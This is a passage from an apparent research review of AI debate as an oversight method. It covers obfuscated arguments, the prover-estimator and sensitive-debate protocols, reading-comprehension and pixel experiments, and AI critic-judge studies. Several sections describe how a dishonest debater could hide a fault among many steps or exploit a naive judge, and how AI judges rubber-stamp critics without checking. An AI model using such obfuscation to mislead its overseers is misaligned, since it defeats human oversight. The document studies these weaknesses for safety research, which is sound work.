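In the example with 1,000 steps, this amounts to giving Bob time to examine all 1,000. He will find the fault, because Alice had to write it down and he can read everything she wrote. The guarantee therefore depends on someone being able to write the full argument. If a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, the argument has a million final steps.

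For some true claims there may be no such argument to write. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer in many cases where she can't prove it to a layperson step by step. Her confidence may come from long experience and from concepts that the layperson lacks. Doubly-efficient debate cannot use that kind of knowledge.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

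Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call writing everything out "a significant sacrifice" in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. An AI programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In their protocol, first released in 2025, Alice expands only a small part of the argument. Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and he doesn't have to find the fault.

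1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and for how they might be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

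Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob's error is measured against the human's judgment in the last round and against his own next set of estimates in earlier rounds, so he cannot keep changing his estimates without penalty.

Suppose Alice arranges her 1,000 steps as ten subclaims, each with ten parts of ten steps. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but has no idea where the fault is. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. In the next round he gives each part 99%, and in the last he gives each step 99.9%. Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the human finds that the step is true and Alice gains 0.001, and in the remaining case she loses 0.999. Her average gain from hiding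 a fault that neither of them can find is therefore zero.

A dishonest Bob could try the same trick on a sound argument. He could give every step of a true 1,000-step argument 99.9% and insist that the conclusion is false. Each of his estimates would be only 0.001 away from the truth, so an honest Alice would earn almost nothing by correcting one. This is why the protocol needs a stability condition. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance

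ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors are linked.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 40 out of 60 did. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, an average of 0.8 will be wrong, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 0.8/10, or 8%. That is four times 2%, so ρ is 4. To make the conclusion look certainly false, a dishonest Bob would have to doubt those 40 studies by at least 25 percentage points on average, which leaves Alice a large error to point out. In a chain where all 1,000 steps must hold, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion look false.

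The main theorem is that an honest Alice expects a positive payoff against any Bob if she has a stable way to split the claim and can answer every subclaim herself. If she often lies, some Bob can hold her payoff below what she would get by being honest, even when her way of splitting the claim is unstable. When Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can (a Stackelberg equilibrium), she does best by answering almost all questions correctly, provided nearly all of them meet the conditions for honest success. This result is an average over many questions, so it does not guarantee that the judge can tell who is right about any particular one.

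An honest Alice can therefore lose if every way she knows of splitting a claim is fragile, even when both debaters know that the claim is true. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims. For code, they suggest that Alice supply enough reliable tests that her argument does not depend on any single one. The tests of the payment software would not have met this standard, since none simulated a time-out.

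The abstract describes Bob's computing needs as "comparable" to Alice's, but the bound on them contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the ten-way split above would be impractical if Bob really needed that much. He may need far less, since this is only an upper bound. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to build him, because its procedure needs the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find him another way. The 2025 version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed for the July 2026 revision.

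### Sensitive debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice splits it the same way. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Bob only needs to know how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false.

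Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins every time if she can split the claim within the limit at every level and work out the answers. If her original answer is wrong, she loses each run with probability at least

1/ρ^d

whatever she does, as long as Bob follows the rules. This holds for every individual question, which makes it a worst-case guarantee. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest no matter how the other one plays. Prover-estimator debate offers neither, because it works on average and the best Bob depends on what Alice does.

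These guarantees require repeated debates. With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob is guaranteed to catch a wrong answer in only 1 of every 64 runs on average. About 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and each run can end in a human judgment. If every claim rested on 99 published papers, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. Up to 190 or so is far fewer, but still far more than the small, fixed number that doubly-efficient debate requires.

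The paper also shows that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box that the debaters can consult but not inspect. When each of three levels has a sensitivity of at least 4, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 judgments to be right 95% of the time, including Bob's own predictions of what a human would say. (Doubly-efficient debate needs so few human judgments because the debaters do the rest of the checking.) Dropping the opponent does not remove the difficulty either. Li and colleagues note that one result in *How to Avoid Debate*, which uses a single AI, relies on a special case of the same condition.

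The fault hidden among 1,000 steps is as hard to find as before. With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents the chain, even if every step is true. With a limit of 1,000, Bob picks the false step once in 1,000 runs, so twenty runs catch it 2% of the time, the same as twenty random checks. Repeatedly halving the chain doesn't help, because each split has a sensitivity of 2 and ten levels of splitting multiply to 1,024. Sensitive debate works by rejecting arguments in which one hidden fault would matter. That is sensible for a claim about what most studies found, but much less useful for payment software, where one bad line can charge every customer twice.

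### The same thousand steps in direct review

A reviewer who reads 20 of the 1,000 steps also has a 2% chance of finding the fault, and she has no opponent to help her. If Bob can examine only 20 steps too, the debate is no better than reviewing the work directly.

The problem gets worse if the judge takes Bob's failure to find a fault as a sign that there isn't one. Suppose half of 100 long arguments contain a hidden fault, and Bob finds one of the 50 faults. That leaves 99 unrefuted arguments, of which only 50 are sound. When Bob finds no fault in an argument, the judge's confidence that it is sound should therefore rise only from 50% to about 50.5%. A rule that accepts every unrefuted argument would pass 49 of the 50 faulty ones. During training, the same rule would reward Alice for 98% of her obfuscated arguments, so she would learn to produce more of them. A reviewer working alone at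 least knows that she has left 980 steps unread, and can send the work back as too complicated to approve.

In direct review, the judge can also ignore the argument and test the conclusion. The engineer could simulate a time-out and count the charges without reading any of the 1,000 steps. Bob could propose the same test in a debate, and he would win if the judge could see the result. Obfuscation is a threat mainly when no short demonstration like this can show the truth.

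Debate does better than direct review when Bob can check many more steps than a person can. At a minute per step, a reviewer needs nearly 17 hours for 1,000 steps, while an AI might read them all in minutes. If Bob examined 900 of the 1,000 steps and recognised any faulty step among them, he would catch 90% of the faults, and his silence would justify about 91% confidence instead of 50.5%. But Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone with enough computing power to check every step could skip the debate, have both sides write out their proofs, and run an AI checker over them. This is assisted review, and here debate adds little to it except a chance for Alice to answer false alarms.

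None of the three papers that propose these new protocols reports an experiment with language models. It is therefore unknown how sensitive real models' arguments are, or whether a trained Bob would give probabilities that Alice cannot exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities that two models give to each step of an argument, and training Bob several times for every update to Alice. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, but they measured how often judges chose the right answer in ordinary debates. The evidence that debaters obfuscate still comes from the people who argued about icebergs, and a commenter on the 2020 post cautions that AI models may be better at obfuscating than people are.

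## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

The judges in the physics debates read the same questions as the debaters but understood less of the physics. Many later experimenters weakened the judge in a way that is easier to control, by giving only the debaters a text to read, such as a short story. With this information gap, ordinary people can act as judges, the experimenters know the right answers, and the judge can learn about the story only from the debate.

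In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate with a judge who cannot see the evidence. They wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but most AI systems of the time were less capable than people. So they replaced a debater that "thinks better" than the judge with one that "knows more".

Knowing more is only part of being an expert. If the engineer judging the payment software has no access to the code, the opponent can give her the information she lacks by showing her the line that creates a new reference number, because she can understand what it does. The manager of the shop doesn't read code, so seeing the same line wouldn't help him. He has a capability gap, which more evidence won't close. Some expertise is also hard to quote, such as an experienced physicist's sense that an argument is oddly put together. Experiments with an information gap don't test either problem.

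### Why rivals might reveal what matters

Economists had studied a similar situation decades earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people who want to influence her decision. These people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A used-car seller, for example, might leave a page out of the inspection report but could not rewrite one.

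A sophisticated buyer may not need a second source. She knows which pages the report should contain and what the seller wants, so she assumes that a missing page is bad news, and the seller gains nothing by hiding it. A naive buyer, who considers only the pages in front of her, will pay too much. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve this problem. For instance, two sellers of the same model might both keep quiet about a fault their cars share. But competition can make up for the buyer's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

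With two directly opposed parties, the reasoning is short:

1. Call the decision she would make with all the evidence D.
2. Suppose the parties show her a selection that leads her to some other decision, E.
3. Because their interests are opposed, one of them prefers D to E.
4. That party can get D by showing her the rest of the evidence.
5. So the other party cannot count on keeping her at E.

The party who prefers D must have the missing evidence and enough room to show it, and the judge must understand it when she sees it. She doesn't have to be suspicious or know what might be missing. If an experiment creates only an information gap, she should largely be able to understand the evidence, but a word limit on the debate may leave too little room for it.

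### Digits seen through a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate without language, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six lit pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not change them. The judge ruled for whichever of the two digits it rated higher, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With only four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won 85.2% of debates.

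This comparison overstates debate's advantage because the judge had to choose among ten digits with random pixels but only two in each debate, although the liar could use whichever false digit worked best. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge's first choice among all ten was wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate's advantage over random pixels therefore fell to 15 percentage points with six pixels, about half the earlier figure, and to 11.5 points with four, less than a third of the earlier figure.

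Many of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The liar couldn't forge evidence, but the players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player couldn't refute a false 8 by pointing to a dark area where an 8 would have had a stroke.

The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it could not show whether one player choosing all the pixels would have done as well as two. A successor experiment from August 2026 added this comparison. It used three collections of images, each in an ordinary and an altered version, and revealed four of the 36 cells in each image. The consultant chose which answer to claim, as in open consultancy, and the main measure was how often that answer was correct.

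The first judge had learned only from randomly chosen cells, so a strong consultant could exploit it by finding four cells that made a wrong answer look right. On the ordinary digits, the consultant's answer was correct 90.4% of the time, compared with about 95.3% in debate. On digits altered to remove the simplest visual cues, the consultant's accuracy fell to 72.0%, compared with about 93% in debate. Averaging the judge's guesses over every possible set of four cells, without any debaters, did about as well as debate, with 93.5% on the ordinary digits and 94.7% on the altered ones, so the opponent was mostly preventing the damage that a clever consultant could do.

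Other judges in the experiment trained on cells that the players had chosen, so they learned how players select evidence. They could also see which answer the first player claimed. These judges gained almost nothing from an opponent. Consultancy reached 94.4% on the ordinary digits and the best version of debate reached 94.1%. On a harder set of altered clothing images, debate was ahead by less than one percentage point.

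Milgrom and Roberts made a similar distinction between naive and sophisticated decision-makers, though a small classifier looking at four cells is very different from a person weighing an argument. The 2026 result should lower expectations for debate wherever the judge can practise extensively on cases with known answers. People who oversee AI will often have no such cases, so they may stay closer to the naive judge.

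### Short debates about stories

Most of the evidence about human judges comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experimenters usually kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could look through the whole story as they did so. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

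Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. On the largest group of questions, judges were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who answered said they had come to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

This was hardly a debate, because neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment, again with access to the story. Judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly when they saw only the quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences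 were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

Poorly written arguments don't seem to be the explanation. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments, which averaged more than 7 out of 10. Arguments for the correct answer scored higher than those for the wrong one.

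### Judges who never open the story

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY, but their judges could not open the story. They read only what the debaters wrote and the passages the debaters quoted, which the software highlighted to show that the wording was exact. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be quoted text. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team.

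In 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The data have some weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, the group of debaters changed over the months, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

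Judges also reported how confident they were, and their score depended on it. If p is the probability that a judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue, her score was

log2(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. A judge who was 95% sure would score −0.07 if right and −4.32 if wrong. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they were so often confident and wrong that they would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping.

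Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had the evidence but did not use it well. A more skilled honest debater would fix the problem in debate, whereas judges would find it even harder to get the evidence from a more skilled dishonest consultant.

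With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations it had already used. As a consultant, it was also bad at arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

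A few months later, AI debaters did show an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, write 16 candidates for each argument. A second model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and the same total word limit. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the two answers. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% without help.

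Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They took four language models, strengthened them to different degrees by generating more candidate arguments and selecting among them, and had the resulting 20 debaters compete. A debater's rating depended only on how often the judge chose its side, so the researchers could measure it without knowing the right answers. More persuasive debaters were better at arguing for both sides, but they improved more at arguing for the correct one, so the judge was right more often when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other. With consultants, however, the judge did worse as they became more persuasive.

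This was the most encouraging result of the early experiments because it suggested that debate might improve as AI systems do. But choosing the best of 16 arguments optimizes for winning much less strongly than training a model to win would, and developers had already trained all these models to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are inclined to deceive.

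| Experiment | What the judge could read | With debate | Without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story, for up to five minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | 78% | 80% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 88% | 78% in consultancy, 60% with no help |
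| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | Quotations only | 76% | 54% in consultancy, 48% with no help |

### Why the results changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why they found a benefit from debate and Parrish and colleagues did not. Debates in the Michael study had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. The judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debate because they could not look at the story.

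Later results count against the first two explanations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, even though nobody can reply in a one-turn debate. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters between rounds. Neither test reproduces the open-ended debates of 2023, but together they suggest that a longer exchange or a more active judge would not have improved the 2022 results.

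The debaters' skill probably matters more. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people or the stronger AI models of 2024, but not when they were GPT-4. But skill alone doesn't explain why the arguments written in 2022 didn't help judges, since the people who wrote them were also capable.

The judge's access to the story is a better explanation. A judge who can search the text for five minutes may find what she needs without the debaters' arguments. Debaters can contribute much more when the judge cannot see the story.

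The researchers also changed the comparison, so the earlier and later findings can both be right. In 2022, they tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and well-chosen quotations. In the later studies, they tested whether two opposed debaters are better than one consultant who is lying half the time. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges received both sides' quotations without the arguments, so some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from having an opponent choose half the evidence.

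### Quotations that nobody can forge

Judges in 2022 could click on a quotation and see it in the story. In the later experiments, the judge could not see the story, so software checked the quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, the software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

Verified evidence meets Milgrom and Roberts's requirement, since a debater can leave out an awkward passage but cannot invent a convenient one. The debaters' interests are also directly opposed, because one wins only if the other loses. Khan and colleagues do not cite the economics paper, so the connection is this report's inference. They say that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. They expect that without it, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story and the judge would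 have no way to find out. Irving and colleagues had similarly argued that two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

Verified evidence can affect a debate even when nobody uses it. Irving and colleagues described a game in which two players argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot isn't green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge has good reason to believe Alice about the colour. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, and found it very hard to lie successfully. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, possibly for the same reason. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails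 to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back up everything with evidence.

An opponent is especially useful when someone claims that something is absent from a text. For example, no quotation can prove that a story never mentions a second spaceship. A consultant can deny that there is one, and the judge will see nothing in the consultant's quotations that contradicts this. If there is a second spaceship, an opponent can quote the sentence that mentions it.

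A genuine quotation can still mislead. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one adds that the masters are bounty hunters. The writer defending each answer quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The software could confirm only that the line was in the story, so the judge had to decide what it meant.

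The argument also assumes that the honest side will find the decisive evidence and have room to show it. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. A short story probably contains only a few passages that matter, but a scientific question may depend on dozens of papers that disagree. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well for such questions.

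For the payment software, a tool could easily verify a quoted line of code. The defender's claim that the bank discards duplicate payments is harder to check because the evidence is in the bank's system. Unless the opponent can show the engineer the bank's documentation or a test result, she again has to decide which AI sounds more believable.

### When the judge can read the story

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when Khan and colleagues gave it the whole story, 76% when it judged debates, and 48% with no help. Debate therefore recovered about three fifths of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the text. The gap was much smaller for people. Human judges scored 88% with debate on the questions Khan and colleagues selected from QuALITY. Earlier readers with unlimited time had scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do at least as well on their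 selection.

A judge who has the story and enough time should read it. Debate could at most save her time. A 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the sessions run by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. Their judges also had to write questions and wait for replies, so the real saving was less than 16 minutes.

Many reviewers can check some of the evidence but not all of it. The 2022 experiments come closest to this situation, and in them the arguments added nothing to the quotations. A small experiment from 2026 suggests that a little checking can even make a judge less accurate. AI debaters argued about invented countries, using descriptions that the AI judge could not see, and the judge could ask a few yes-or-no questions of another model that had the text. The larger of the two judges chose the dishonest side in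 1.9% of debates when allowed no questions, 8.8% when allowed one and 9.4% when allowed two. Sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected a claim by the honest debater. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then gave that side too much credit. The low error rate without any checking suggests that the dishonest debaters seldom invented facts, so the questions might have been more useful if they had done so more often.

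The engineer with the 4,000-line change is more like the judges of 2022 than those of 2023 and 2024. She can open any file, and an AI that pointed her to the right dozen lines might give her most of the benefit of a debate. If the change were four million lines long, she could still open any file but read only a tiny part of it, and the later experiments would describe her position better. But those experiments assume that the judge understands whatever the debaters show her. Elasky and colleagues, among others, have since tested judges who can see the whole problem and still struggle to solve it.

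## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but understands less?

The shop's manager, who can't read code, is in the same position as someone supervising an AI that is much better at mathematics than they are. The supervisor can get the whole proof from the AI but can't tell whether it is right. This capability gap is closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve than a hidden story is, because a text is easier to hand over than mathematical ability.

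Researchers usually create a capability gap by having strong AI models argue in front of a weaker one and showing all of them the whole question. The main experiments of this kind have all used AI judges. People may behave differently, since the debates that helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' study did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

### Nine kinds of task

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave the judge two answers to choose from. Three collections came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything. Five of these were text only and covered school mathematics, logic puzzles, college exams, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The sixth combined college-level questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and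 argued for three rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test compares debate with the judge answering alone. On the five text collections where nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate did better depended on which judge was used.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
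|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters. That leaves two judges with informative results, and one small gain between them. The gain is weak evidence, because four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

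Judges who couldn't see the article became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Accuracy varied little from one debater to another when judges could see the whole article, possibly because they relied less on what the debaters told them.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so on tasks where the judge could see everything the AI saw, overall accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy. The loss of right answers is to be expected, because the opponent had to attack whatever answer the first debater chose, even a right one. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose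 freely, even if they chose the same side.

### A critic that is free to agree

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this using proposer-critic debate, in which the critic may agree with the proposer. The critic was a second copy of the proposer. The judge, a weaker model from the same company, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The main baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer without a critic, so no model had to defend an answer it would not have given.

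The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The researchers had good reason to choose their problems carefully. In their earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges accepted wrong programs 90% of the time with debate and 30% in direct review. The researchers traced the difference to faulty problems, and an automated check later flagged 57% of the set's 1,140 problems. Some descriptions had two reasonable readings, and some tests rejected correct programs. A debater could win by truthfully pointing out that a program would fail a bad test.

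Their main measure was macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For the answers that really are right, let P be the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct (precision), and R the share of right answers that the judge accepts (recall). Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The same calculation for wrong answers gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is correct 60% of the time, but her macro-F1 is only 0.375, because her F1 is 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A judge who accepts 40 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is also correct 60% of the time, but her macro-F1 is 0.58.

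Debate raised macro-F1 (scored out of 100) by 14.0 points over open consultancy with Google's Gemini models, 15.7 with Anthropic's Opus models and 14.0 with the larger pair of Alibaba's Qwen models. Simpler judge instructions reduced the gain for that Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Debate had no detectable effect with OpenAI's gpt-oss models (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2), but the experiment could easily have missed gains smaller than three to five points.

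The table below shows the error rates for the same experiments. The first model in each pair is the proposer and critic, and the second is the judge. The "critic alone" column shows how often the critic's own opinion of the solution was wrong.

| Models | Critic alone | Direct review | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 9.1% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
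| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 21.9% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 10.7% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 20.3% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 23.7% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The format also changed which errors the judge made. In direct review, Opus 4.5 rejected right answers in 21.0% of all its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. When the proposer defended its answer (consultancy), wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% but wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%. Adding a critic (debate) lowered wrongful acceptances to 18.5%, reversing most of that rise, and kept wrongful rejections low, at 0.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, wrongful acceptances rose from 13.3% in direct review to 18.3% in consultancy, but were only 8.3% in debate, lower than in direct review.

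When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal discussed the results in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it favours judges who accept about as often as they reject. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more, so it might score lower for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied with debate's gains in plain accuracy, which were 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. All three were statistically significant, so the objection makes debate's advantage smaller but doesn't fully account for it.

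### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

The table above supports the first condition. In the three pairings that gained, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did in direct review. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic made only slightly fewer. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

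To examine the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings that gained, the judge had checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. The judge in the smaller Qwen pair checked in 61–67% of cases without a critic and 25–53% with one.

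One programming problem shows how a critic can help the judge. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. With three points the total cannot be less than 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program accepted smaller totals. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge made up a new test case, found that the program failed it and rejected the program.

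In the other, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The gpt-oss critic named that input. The judge replied with a table that wrongly included a special rule for zero in the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

These examples are persuasive, but the second condition has not been tested separately, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. If the critic knows no more than the judge, the judge has little to gain from the criticism however carefully it checks. A proper test would pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check. Five pairings is also a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and no person verified Claude's reading of the transcripts.

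Their June 2026 update casts more doubt on whether the judges were checking. It reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The other two judges for which it gives figures showed the same pattern. Some of the drop is expected because critics tend to go wrong on harder problems. But the update concludes that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge copied the critic.

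If the judge only copies the critic, developers could save money by using the critic's opinion as the verdict. They want a judge because they may not be able to trust the critic, but nobody told the critics in this experiment to mislead. The same commenter said the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI marker with extra steps, and argued that oversight research needs debaters who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. Their results therefore show that a weak judge can benefit from a competent critic, but not what happens when the critic is dishonest.

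### A single critique does as well

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Removing them made no measurable difference in the three pairings that gained, and the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The critique alone cost between a quarter and a half as much as the full debate.

Here, a solution with one critique counts as assisted review. The result therefore supports giving the judge an AI critic but gives no reason to let the proposer reply. Rebuttals might still be useful during training, which the experiment did not cover. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

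The critic helps much less when the judge is already good. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the debaters, open consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

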